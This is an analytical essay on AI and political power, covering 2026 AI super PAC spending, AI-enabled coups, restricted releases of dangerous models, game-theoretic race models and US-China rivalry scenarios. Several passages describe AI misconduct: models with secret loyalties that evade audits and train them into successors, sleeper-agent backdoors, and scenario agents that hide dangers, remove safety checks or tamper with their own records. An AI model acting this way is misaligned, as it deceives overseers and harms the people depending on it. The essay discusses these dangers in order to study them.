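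A high win rate makes a super PAC more feared, and it can get one by backing candidates who would have won anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was just over 90%, but it was only about 56% in the competitive races, where its money might have changed the result.

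AI money came from opposing camps. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the spending by who paid and what they wanted.

| Groups | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
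| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

By Gage's figures, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, of which only $27.9 million came from the side that wanted light regulation. The opponents of light regulation had more money, and a good part of it came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its donations on elections.

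The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept one critic out of Congress but had not gotten a friendlier candidate, and few groups could afford to spend that much in many districts.

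After that the AI super PACs grew cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent more to back Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other competitive race that autumn. Estimates range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

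Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry super PACs failed and that members of Congress will fear them less. The second conclusion seems right, but the first is much harder to judge because Democrats were winning almost everywhere and flipped more than 40 House seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had a perfect record against eleven targets, but they counted one senator twice, and nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the crypto and AI industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but the largest loss by far was $64 million of crypto money in Ohio.

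Observers also disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Many of them might have voted Democratic anyway, so the poll is compatible with Hashim's view.

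The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures on data centres, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41, with no party's candidate on the ballot. But these votes concerned buildings, electricity and water, and a person can oppose a nearby data centre without having any opinion on how to license frontier models. Money has more influence on questions that few voters follow, such as how far a federal law should override state laws. After the midterms, AI companies may have good reason to shift their spending from campaigns to lobbying.

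### Seizing power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme possibility. It starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the electricity on, and any of these groups can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

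AI that could do these jobs as well as people would remove that check, and a few people, or even one, might then be able to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen in established democracies too. They consider heads of state and military commanders as well as leaders of AI companies, and identify three ways AI would help such people take power.

In the simplest case, a government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader. Human soldiers in a democracy have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and some do, but nobody has to give an AI system the same duty. If the designers of a robot force specify only that it should follow the chain of command, it will obey a president who orders it to surround the legislature.

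An AI model's loyalty could also be secret. Someone in charge of training could build a model that behaves normally for customers and inspectors but serves that person's interests at critical moments. The model might end up running military equipment that had passed every security test. If it also worked on AI research, it could train the same hidden loyalty into its successors without further human help.

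Some experimental evidence suggests that tests can miss hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and in some cases, training the models against examples of it taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. But such a trigger is crude. A useful secret loyalty would have to work in situations its creator had not foreseen, and nobody had shown how to do that reliably when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing.

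Today, a plot to give a frontier model a hidden loyalty would have many potential witnesses, because large teams work on these models and any member might notice something odd in the training data. Automating AI research would leave fewer people who could find or report the loyalty, because AI systems would write the code, run the experiments and check the results.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to a very capable model. Suppose a developer can run a million copies of its best system and an executive sets aside 1% of them for private work. The executive then has 10,000 expert assistants for hacking, weapons design, political strategy or persuasion that won't resign or call a journalist. Rivals and regulators with weaker models might not understand what was happening in time to stop it.

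Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies for each danger. Developers should make rules against helping with a coup and enforce them on their own executives as well as customers. They should have independent experts audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several parties so that no group has them alone. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, because a plotter would then have to corrupt all of them.

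The argument depends on AI that is much more capable and much more trusted than the systems of 2026. The danger is serious if armies and ministries automate a large part of their work before anyone has settled whom the systems should obey. If they settle that first, or keep people in enough key posts, a plotter still needs followers. Armed forces are usually slow to trust new equipment with lethal decisions, which makes them more likely to settle the question first, but fear of a rival could make them hurry.

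### Two private decisions about dangerous capabilities

Exclusive access already exists in a milder form, because developers decide who can use their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of how much better the model was at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

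There was a good case for limiting the release to chosen organisations. A model that can break into software can also help defenders test it, and early access lets them repair widely used programs before criminals get similar tools. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found less evidence of a practical gain in discovering flaws, which is what defenders need most. The evidence is therefore stronger for the danger of a general release than for the benefit to the chosen organisations.

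Whatever the benefit, Anthropic decided who was on the list. A hospital or small software company that was left off had to wait and could not appeal to any public body. The wait was fairly short, because on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic still decided which ones.

A more serious case followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on advances in cryptography that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption and related methods that protect the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and said that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

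Secrecy is easy to defend here because replacing cryptography in banks, phones and government networks can take years, and a published method would help attackers throughout that time. Security researchers commonly warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. The companies also told everyone to move to the newer standards, which an organisation can do without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

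Telling one government first is harder to justify to everyone else, because a government that knows of such a weakness can exploit it to read other countries' messages as well as protect its own. The United States was an obvious place to begin, since much of the world uses standards it sets. The Record (2026) reported that the American government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, which gave the public at least one check from outside the companies and the United States. Countries with less friendly relations with Washington had to rely on the statement.

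Both decisions look defensible, and an official might well have made the same ones. But an official would have had to answer to a minister or a legislature for the choice of recipients and the length of the delay. Here, executives set the terms and voters learned about them afterwards. The arrangement also depended on the judgement of whichever company made the discovery. A company with worse judgement or greater financial trouble might have sold early access to the highest bidder.

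### Whether competition protects the public

Since two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, a third could probably find them too. Competition limits how long one company can keep a capability to itself. It also gives customers alternatives, and in 2026 it divided the industry's campaign money, which a single dominant company could have spent on one side. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls competition policy, together with changes to political institutions, a critical tool for managing the effects of AI on democracy.

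The benefits are less certain when several companies are close to building AI that can do research better than people. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this case. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, had one dominant American developer. In the new one, a company called OpenBrain leads two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, by only a month.

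None of the three dares to slow down. They also need money for chips and electricity, so they sell powerful agents earlier than they would without rivals. One of NeuroMorph's agents updates the software that dispenses medicines in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the AI had identified the danger but had not reported it.

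The deaths lead to protests, and Congress requires developers to hand over their models for government testing. The scenario's author regards early release as an advantage of competition. It does some damage, but it lets the public and politicians see what AI can do while they still have time to respond. A single developer with no rivals could keep its best system inside the company until it was much more powerful.

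Competition helps in another way in October 2027, when a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against its creators. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other. The results are unclear, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. But the government has another American model to fall back on, so it can shut Agent-4 down without abandoning the field. More companies also mean more varied models. The author is unsure whether that is good, because it raises both the chance that at least one model is safe and the chance that at least one is not.

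Three nearly equal companies become one dominant project in less than a year. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. A committee of government employees and company leaders makes the merged project's most important decisions. The project uses 20% of its compute for safety, while the competing companies used between 3% and 9%.

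These figures are the author's inventions, so they aren't evidence of how real companies would behave. Some of the good fortune also comes from the author's assumptions. The author admits to being more optimistic than the rest of the AI Futures Project about making AI do what its developers intend, and gave little weight to the effect of competition on safety work because OpenBrain spent so little on safety even in *AI 2027*. The merger is the most believable part. A government that thinks it is in an emergency has strong reasons to pool scarce chips, and competition policy would be unlikely to stop it.

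Competition between AI suppliers protects customers while the market stays open. It offers much less protection against a coup. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one person to control every military system, but competition also gives each supplier a reason to cut short the audits that might expose a secret loyalty in its AI.

### Courts, force and licences

One objection to the idea that control of AI can become political power is that companies have no armies. A state can fine a company, seize its buildings, arrest its directors or forbid it to sell a product. In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Transformer reported, and the company sued the Pentagon in response. Its need to go to court suggests that it was still subject to state power.

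Congress could go further. Hashim expects the new Democratic majorities to pass a law early in 2027 that sets strict safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Local governments have power too, because every data centre needs land, electricity and permits. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. The companies in Silicon Blackmail can threaten to leave a state, but real companies also have to persuade states to let them build data centres there.

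This is a strong objection in the case of the United States. In an emergency the American government could take over the data centres and keep the service running, much as the president does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. China could do the same with its own developers, but most other governments could not. A European court can fine an American developer and close its local office, but it can't seize chips in Texas or model weights in California. If the developer then withdrew its service, the European government would have no way to restore it. Such governments would need to prepare with their own data centres, tested open-weight models and contracts with more than one supplier.

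Even in the United States, the state can be strong without being under democratic control. A president can act more quickly and secretly than legislatures and courts usually do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state at least as much as about company executives, because a head of state already commands an army. If a president forced a developer to hand over its best model, the company would lose its private power over the model. But unless Congress and the courts could see how the president used it, the order would also give one person the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

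## Why rival companies and states race

Close competition gives both AI companies and states a reason to cut short their safety checks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how strong that reason is in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds advanced AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

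Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − D, so its chance of a safe win is just under s − D. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the model gives these figures:

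| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Follower's expected payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The teams are equally skilled in all three rows and differ only in how much they mind losing. In the last row, the follower has nothing to lose, so the leader cuts its precautions until it would stay ahead even of a follower that takes none.

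These are the lowest risks possible in the model, and they assume that the leader chooses its safety level first. If both teams choose at the same time, some more dangerous outcomes are also stable. With e at 0.5, for example, the leader could choose 0.3 and the follower 0.1. Their scores would tie, and if the leader wins ties, neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### More teams and more information

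Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give the following risks if the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
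| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

More surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that sees a rival just behind will drop precautions to stay ahead, but it can't tell whether the race is close if it knows nothing about anyone's capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. In 2026 public benchmarks put the leading companies within a few points of one another, so the companies know much more about how close the race is.

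### What later models change

The 2013 model has a single winner, a disaster that hurts everyone equally and no agreements between teams. Real AI companies have no obvious finish line, since they earn money throughout and take turns in the lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of them, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

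The firms can then hold back without a contract. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

A simple case shows how much risk the firms might accept. Let k be the yearly growth in both firms' profits if they race side by side, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of their top speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, they earn more by slowing down together only when that risk is above

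(1 − g) × k

If profits grow 20% a year and safety improves at half the firms' top speed, two firms that cared only about profit would prefer a joint race whenever the yearly chance of catastrophe was below 10%. The public would presumably want to stop at a much lower risk, because people outside the firms have more to lose than the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that cared about those wider losses would slow down more readily.

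They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but teams in that older model choose only once and can't react to what they learn. Frontier companies release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely, so the newer model describes them better.

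*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a bleaker result, in which players race however large the disaster might be. If a company expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system next month regardless, the disaster is equally likely whether or not the company deploys its own, so its choice affects only who gets the profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so the leader lowers it by pausing. The size of the disaster affects a company's decision only if the company thinks its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. A company with a lead of several months has good reason to think so, but one in a three-way tie has much less.

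Some disasters mainly hurt the company that causes them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which the careless developer alone bears the risk. The risk of lawsuits over a faulty product fits this model fairly well and gives the maker a reason to be careful. A model in which everyone shares the risk is a better fit for an AI system that escapes human control.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a shared risk and a commercial prize speed up three competing companies. Racing companies would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of compute they use for research, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures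 Project example, so the comparison between the two cases is more useful than either number.

Most of the extra speed comes from competition for customers and profits. A rule that required every company to use a quarter of its compute for safety would reduce the risk only to 54%, because each would still gain by arriving early. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, since its rivals would slow only part of the way. But if all the companies published their discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

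The companies' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not address how fast they develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan points out that it has no penalties and leaves each company as much reason to hurry as before, although the audits could still make the work safer.

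Firms could also agree in advance to share extraordinarily large profits, which would make losing the race less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to such a promise. Sharing works like a reduction in enmity, e. If it lowered e from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

### The security dilemma

States can't easily share a victory in this way, because they fear losing their safety. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too. Both end up less secure, even if neither wants dominance. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

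In 1978 another political scientist, Robert Jervis, argued that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is used to train a medical assistant or to plan a missile strike.

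Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it is safe. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can arise.

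| Situation | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both states think losing control would be far worse than losing the race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would rather pause together but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about catastrophe |
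| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, usually when they are nearly level |

People who call a pause unrealistic usually assume preemption, where a state would break any promise it could break unnoticed. In the trust situation, a state would keep its promise if it were confident that the other side would too, so ways of checking are much more useful to it. Roussel and colleagues think growing concern about losing control is making a pause more plausible, though they see limited room for one at present. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what a president or a general believes.

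### The Arms Race storyline

In Arms Race, Özcan and colleagues describe how the security dilemma could play out between the United States and China. Their scenario begins in 2025 with a worsening trade war and a growing belief that AI will decide which country is stronger. Intelligence agencies in both countries get early access to the best models and use them for spying and hacking.

In mid-2026 a company called FrontierAI shows the US National Security Council a model that has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The president fears that China is about to overtake the United States and secretly brings the three leading American developers into one project, known to only 200 people. China finds out anyway, combines its own developers into a consortium that stops publishing model weights, and plans to steal American weights. It delays the theft because it will probably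 get only one chance and the models keep getting better.

Early in 2027 Chinese agents copy several of FrontierAI's models with the help of an insider. American officials notice but keep quiet. A month later they stop European companies from selling China chipmaking machines and spare parts. By June China has caught up, although it struggles to run the stolen models on its own chips and won't put them directly into military systems in case someone has tampered with them. Within a year it has fallen behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how.

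In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and sets it back a month. China disrupts power grids near American data centres, but this has little effect because the data centres have gas generators. China's leaders expect the United States to build superhuman AI before 2029, and they worry that it could neutralise their nuclear weapons. In July they publicly offer a joint pause on military AI, linked to what China will do about Taiwan. The United States refuses because it has no reliable way to check that China would comply.

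In the first ending, Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated so much of their command systems that missiles launch within seconds and people barely review the decisions. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers, and explosions destroy Taiwan's main chip factories. China strikes several American data centres, and the United States hits Chinese ones and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

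In the other ending, Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI projects. The two countries agree to pause some military AI, with concessions on tariffs, minerals and chip exports. Outside auditors watch data centres and chip factories, but both governments still suspect hidden sites. Commercial AI faces sweeping restrictions because ordinary use is now hard to tell from secret training. The EU gains influence as the main enforcer, and by 2029 three wary blocs are waiting for tamper-proof chips that might make the truce easier to check.

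Most of the escalation is believable, because each government reacts to something it has reason to fear. But much of it depends on Taiwan. American intelligence finds signs of a planned invasion before either secret project exists, so the war might have come without an AI race. In Multipolar World, the governments accept auditors soon after the United States refused a pause because nobody could check it. They still couldn't check everything, but a nuclear crisis had made them willing to accept less certainty.

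### The gap between the United States and China

The Arms Race trajectory depends on China being close enough to frighten the United States, and by late 2026 China's best models were that close. The American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, a longer lag than the average Epoch AI found for open-weight models. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to match one American model, but the best closed models were still 11 to 12 points ahead on a separate index.

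China was further behind in hacking, which matters more to a security agency. In a British and American study of cyberattack ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The gap in compute is far wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used sales figures to work out which chips it used. They estimated that its computing capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.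 They expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Two sites don't represent two countries, but chip production shows a gap in the same direction. Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

American export controls are a large part of the reason. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines and parts needed to make them. One part in short supply there is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, it would still produce only about a ninth as much computing power.

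The controls can still lose much of their effect if Washington loosens them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million exported H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip, would exceed everything China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It argues for strict controls on the grounds that those chips would help Chinese developers close the gap in models and compete for data centre business abroad.

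Controls also have side effects. The German broadcaster DW reported that shortages of high-end chips led Chinese firms to concentrate on cheaper, openly available models that are good enough for most uses. Those models now compete with American ones worldwide. Chinese leaders may also see a policy meant to protect an American lead as an attempt to keep their country permanently weaker, which is how a security dilemma starts.

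### How far each government is racing

The Trump administration calls the competition a race, and titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The research organisation RAND has since set out seven possible American strategies towards superintelligence. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark says he thinks current policy is closest to the one called acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe. He compares the policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in the question.

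China's official aim appears to be different. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Chan is only one American specialist, and a government could hide a more ambitious project. Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. China's spending on compute can't confirm the government's aim, because export controls would keep it low whatever Beijing wanted.

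The real rivalry resembles the one in Arms Race, but by December 2026 it had not gone as far. Moonshot was still releasing open-weight models at a time when the fictional China had stopped. The real president signed a public accord with six companies during the months when the fictional president was secretly merging three, though a well-kept secret project would leave little trace. The larger danger may be that Washington races against a goal China doesn't have and persuades Beijing to adopt it.

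### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think fear of sabotage could restrain such a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that no great power would let a rival approach AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project, hack its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would gain little by rushing. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists in a basic form. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to put large data centres far from cities.

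The comparison with nuclear weapons, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned in a 2025 commentary for RAND, has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until someone attacks. A saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, perhaps on thin evidence. Jason Ross Arnold made a related criticism the same year in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Spies can count chips and still miss a better algorithm, or mistake routine work for a breakthrough and start a needless conflict. In Cottier and Bye's study, the top of the range was almost four times the bottom even with good satellite images, and they could not tell from cooling towers what the chips were computing.

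The United States is also more exposed to sabotage than China, because a few enormous sites hold a lot of its compute. China could do great damage with a few attacks, and the United States would have less to hit in return. Sabotage can't undo a theft either, because copied weights survive the loss of any one data centre. In Arms Race, the exchange of cyberattacks delays China by a month and leaves its leaders more desperate.

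RAND's list includes a version that is more demanding for the United States. In that strategy, as Clark summarises it, the country halts its own frontier development above set limits and uses every kind of national power to keep foreign projects within the same limits, destroying the projects if necessary. Other states can more easily accept a threat to enforce a limit if the country making it also obeys the limit, though they would still have had no part in setting it. Fudenberg and Koh describe a much milder threat, in which each side holds back today because it knows that the other would otherwise return to full speed. This doesn't require military force, but it works only if both sides dislike an all-out race.

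### When racing is the better choice

The argument for racing is that a country that holds back may only let someone worse win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The 2013 payoffs can show when this argument holds.

Suppose two states racing each other have a 60% chance of a safe outcome and are equally likely to win. If one stands aside, the other can take more care, and the chance of a safe outcome rises to 80%. Say each state values winning safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and its rival winning safely at 1 − e. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e/2) and standing aside is worth 0.8 × (1 − e), so racing is better if e is above 0.4. A government that thinks life under its rival's dominance would be more than 40% as bad as a catastrophe should therefore race,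 even though that doubles the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%.

Supporters of racing also rightly point out that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful. This follows from s = D/e. With enmity (e) at 0.5, doubling the lead (D) from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 0.6 to 0.2. This is probably the best argument for export controls. But if the controls also double the enmity, the risk returns to 0.6. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

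The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the rival would otherwise win. China is months behind in models and much further behind in compute, so the United States could probably slow down for a few months without losing its lead. Halting for several years while China continued would be a much bigger gamble. The argument also leaves out the possibility that both states slow down, which both prefer in the trust situation.

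The incentive to race also depends on whether a lead would last. RAND treats it as an open question whether any country can gain a decisive advantage. If rivals keep copying each advance within months, the winner accepts a permanent increase in risk for a temporary lead. Winning is worth more if automated research lets the leader pull away, but the systems are also more dangerous in that case.

The answer depends heavily on e, which engineers cannot measure. In Arms Race, Chinese leaders come to see American dominance as a threat to the survival of the Communist Party, which is different from a threat to the people it governs. Leaders elsewhere may also fear a loss of power more than their citizens do. Legislators could at least debate the race in public and ask voters how much risk they would accept to win it.

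## What an arms race does to government and public oversight

Voters can judge an AI arms race only if they know what the competing systems can do and who decides how fast to build them. In ordinary times, a company chooses when to release a model, customers choose whether to buy it, legislators write general rules in public, and courts hear complaints. All of this is slow, and a foreign rival can learn a lot by watching. Officials who fear that rival have good reasons to want decisions made faster, in private and by fewer people, and they can do most of this with powers they already have.

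### How decisions move to fewer people

If a government classifies information about a model's hacking abilities, it can still brief a few legislators, but they can't repeat what they heard to colleagues or voters.

Ministries can use procurement contracts to influence companies. A legislature votes on the budget, but officials and executives negotiate the contract conditions. In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group was going from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, The Cipher Brief reported. A company hoping for a share of such a budget may accept conditions that no law requires.

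Emergency powers let the executive act before explaining its decisions, often under laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act, for example, in 1950, during the Korean War. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

Licensing makes each release depend on an official's approval. A licensing law can set public criteria and allow appeals, but neither exists in an informal system where companies ask permission because they saw what happened to a competitor.

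A government can go further and pool frontier development in one centralised, state-directed project. This leaves no independent company to refuse an order or tell the public about it.

### The secret project in AI 2027

All of these powers except formal licensing appear in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team, which included former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, meant it as a forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, but their median dates were somewhat later.

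In January 2027 the leading American company, OpenBrain, keeps its model Agent-2 private. The only people who know what the model can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because nobody else could stop the company. When someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, industry leaders who advise the president talk him out of it. He instead adds security conditions to the company's contract with the Defense Department.

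China then steals Agent-2, and the government tightens security. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. A new contract term requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who worry about AI safety. It fears the last group might talk to the press. By August the government is wiretapping employees. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the British see nothing.

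Most of these measures have a sensible purpose, since the spies are real, but they also remove the people most likely to raise an alarm. The public learns about the newest model, Agent-4, only in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against them.

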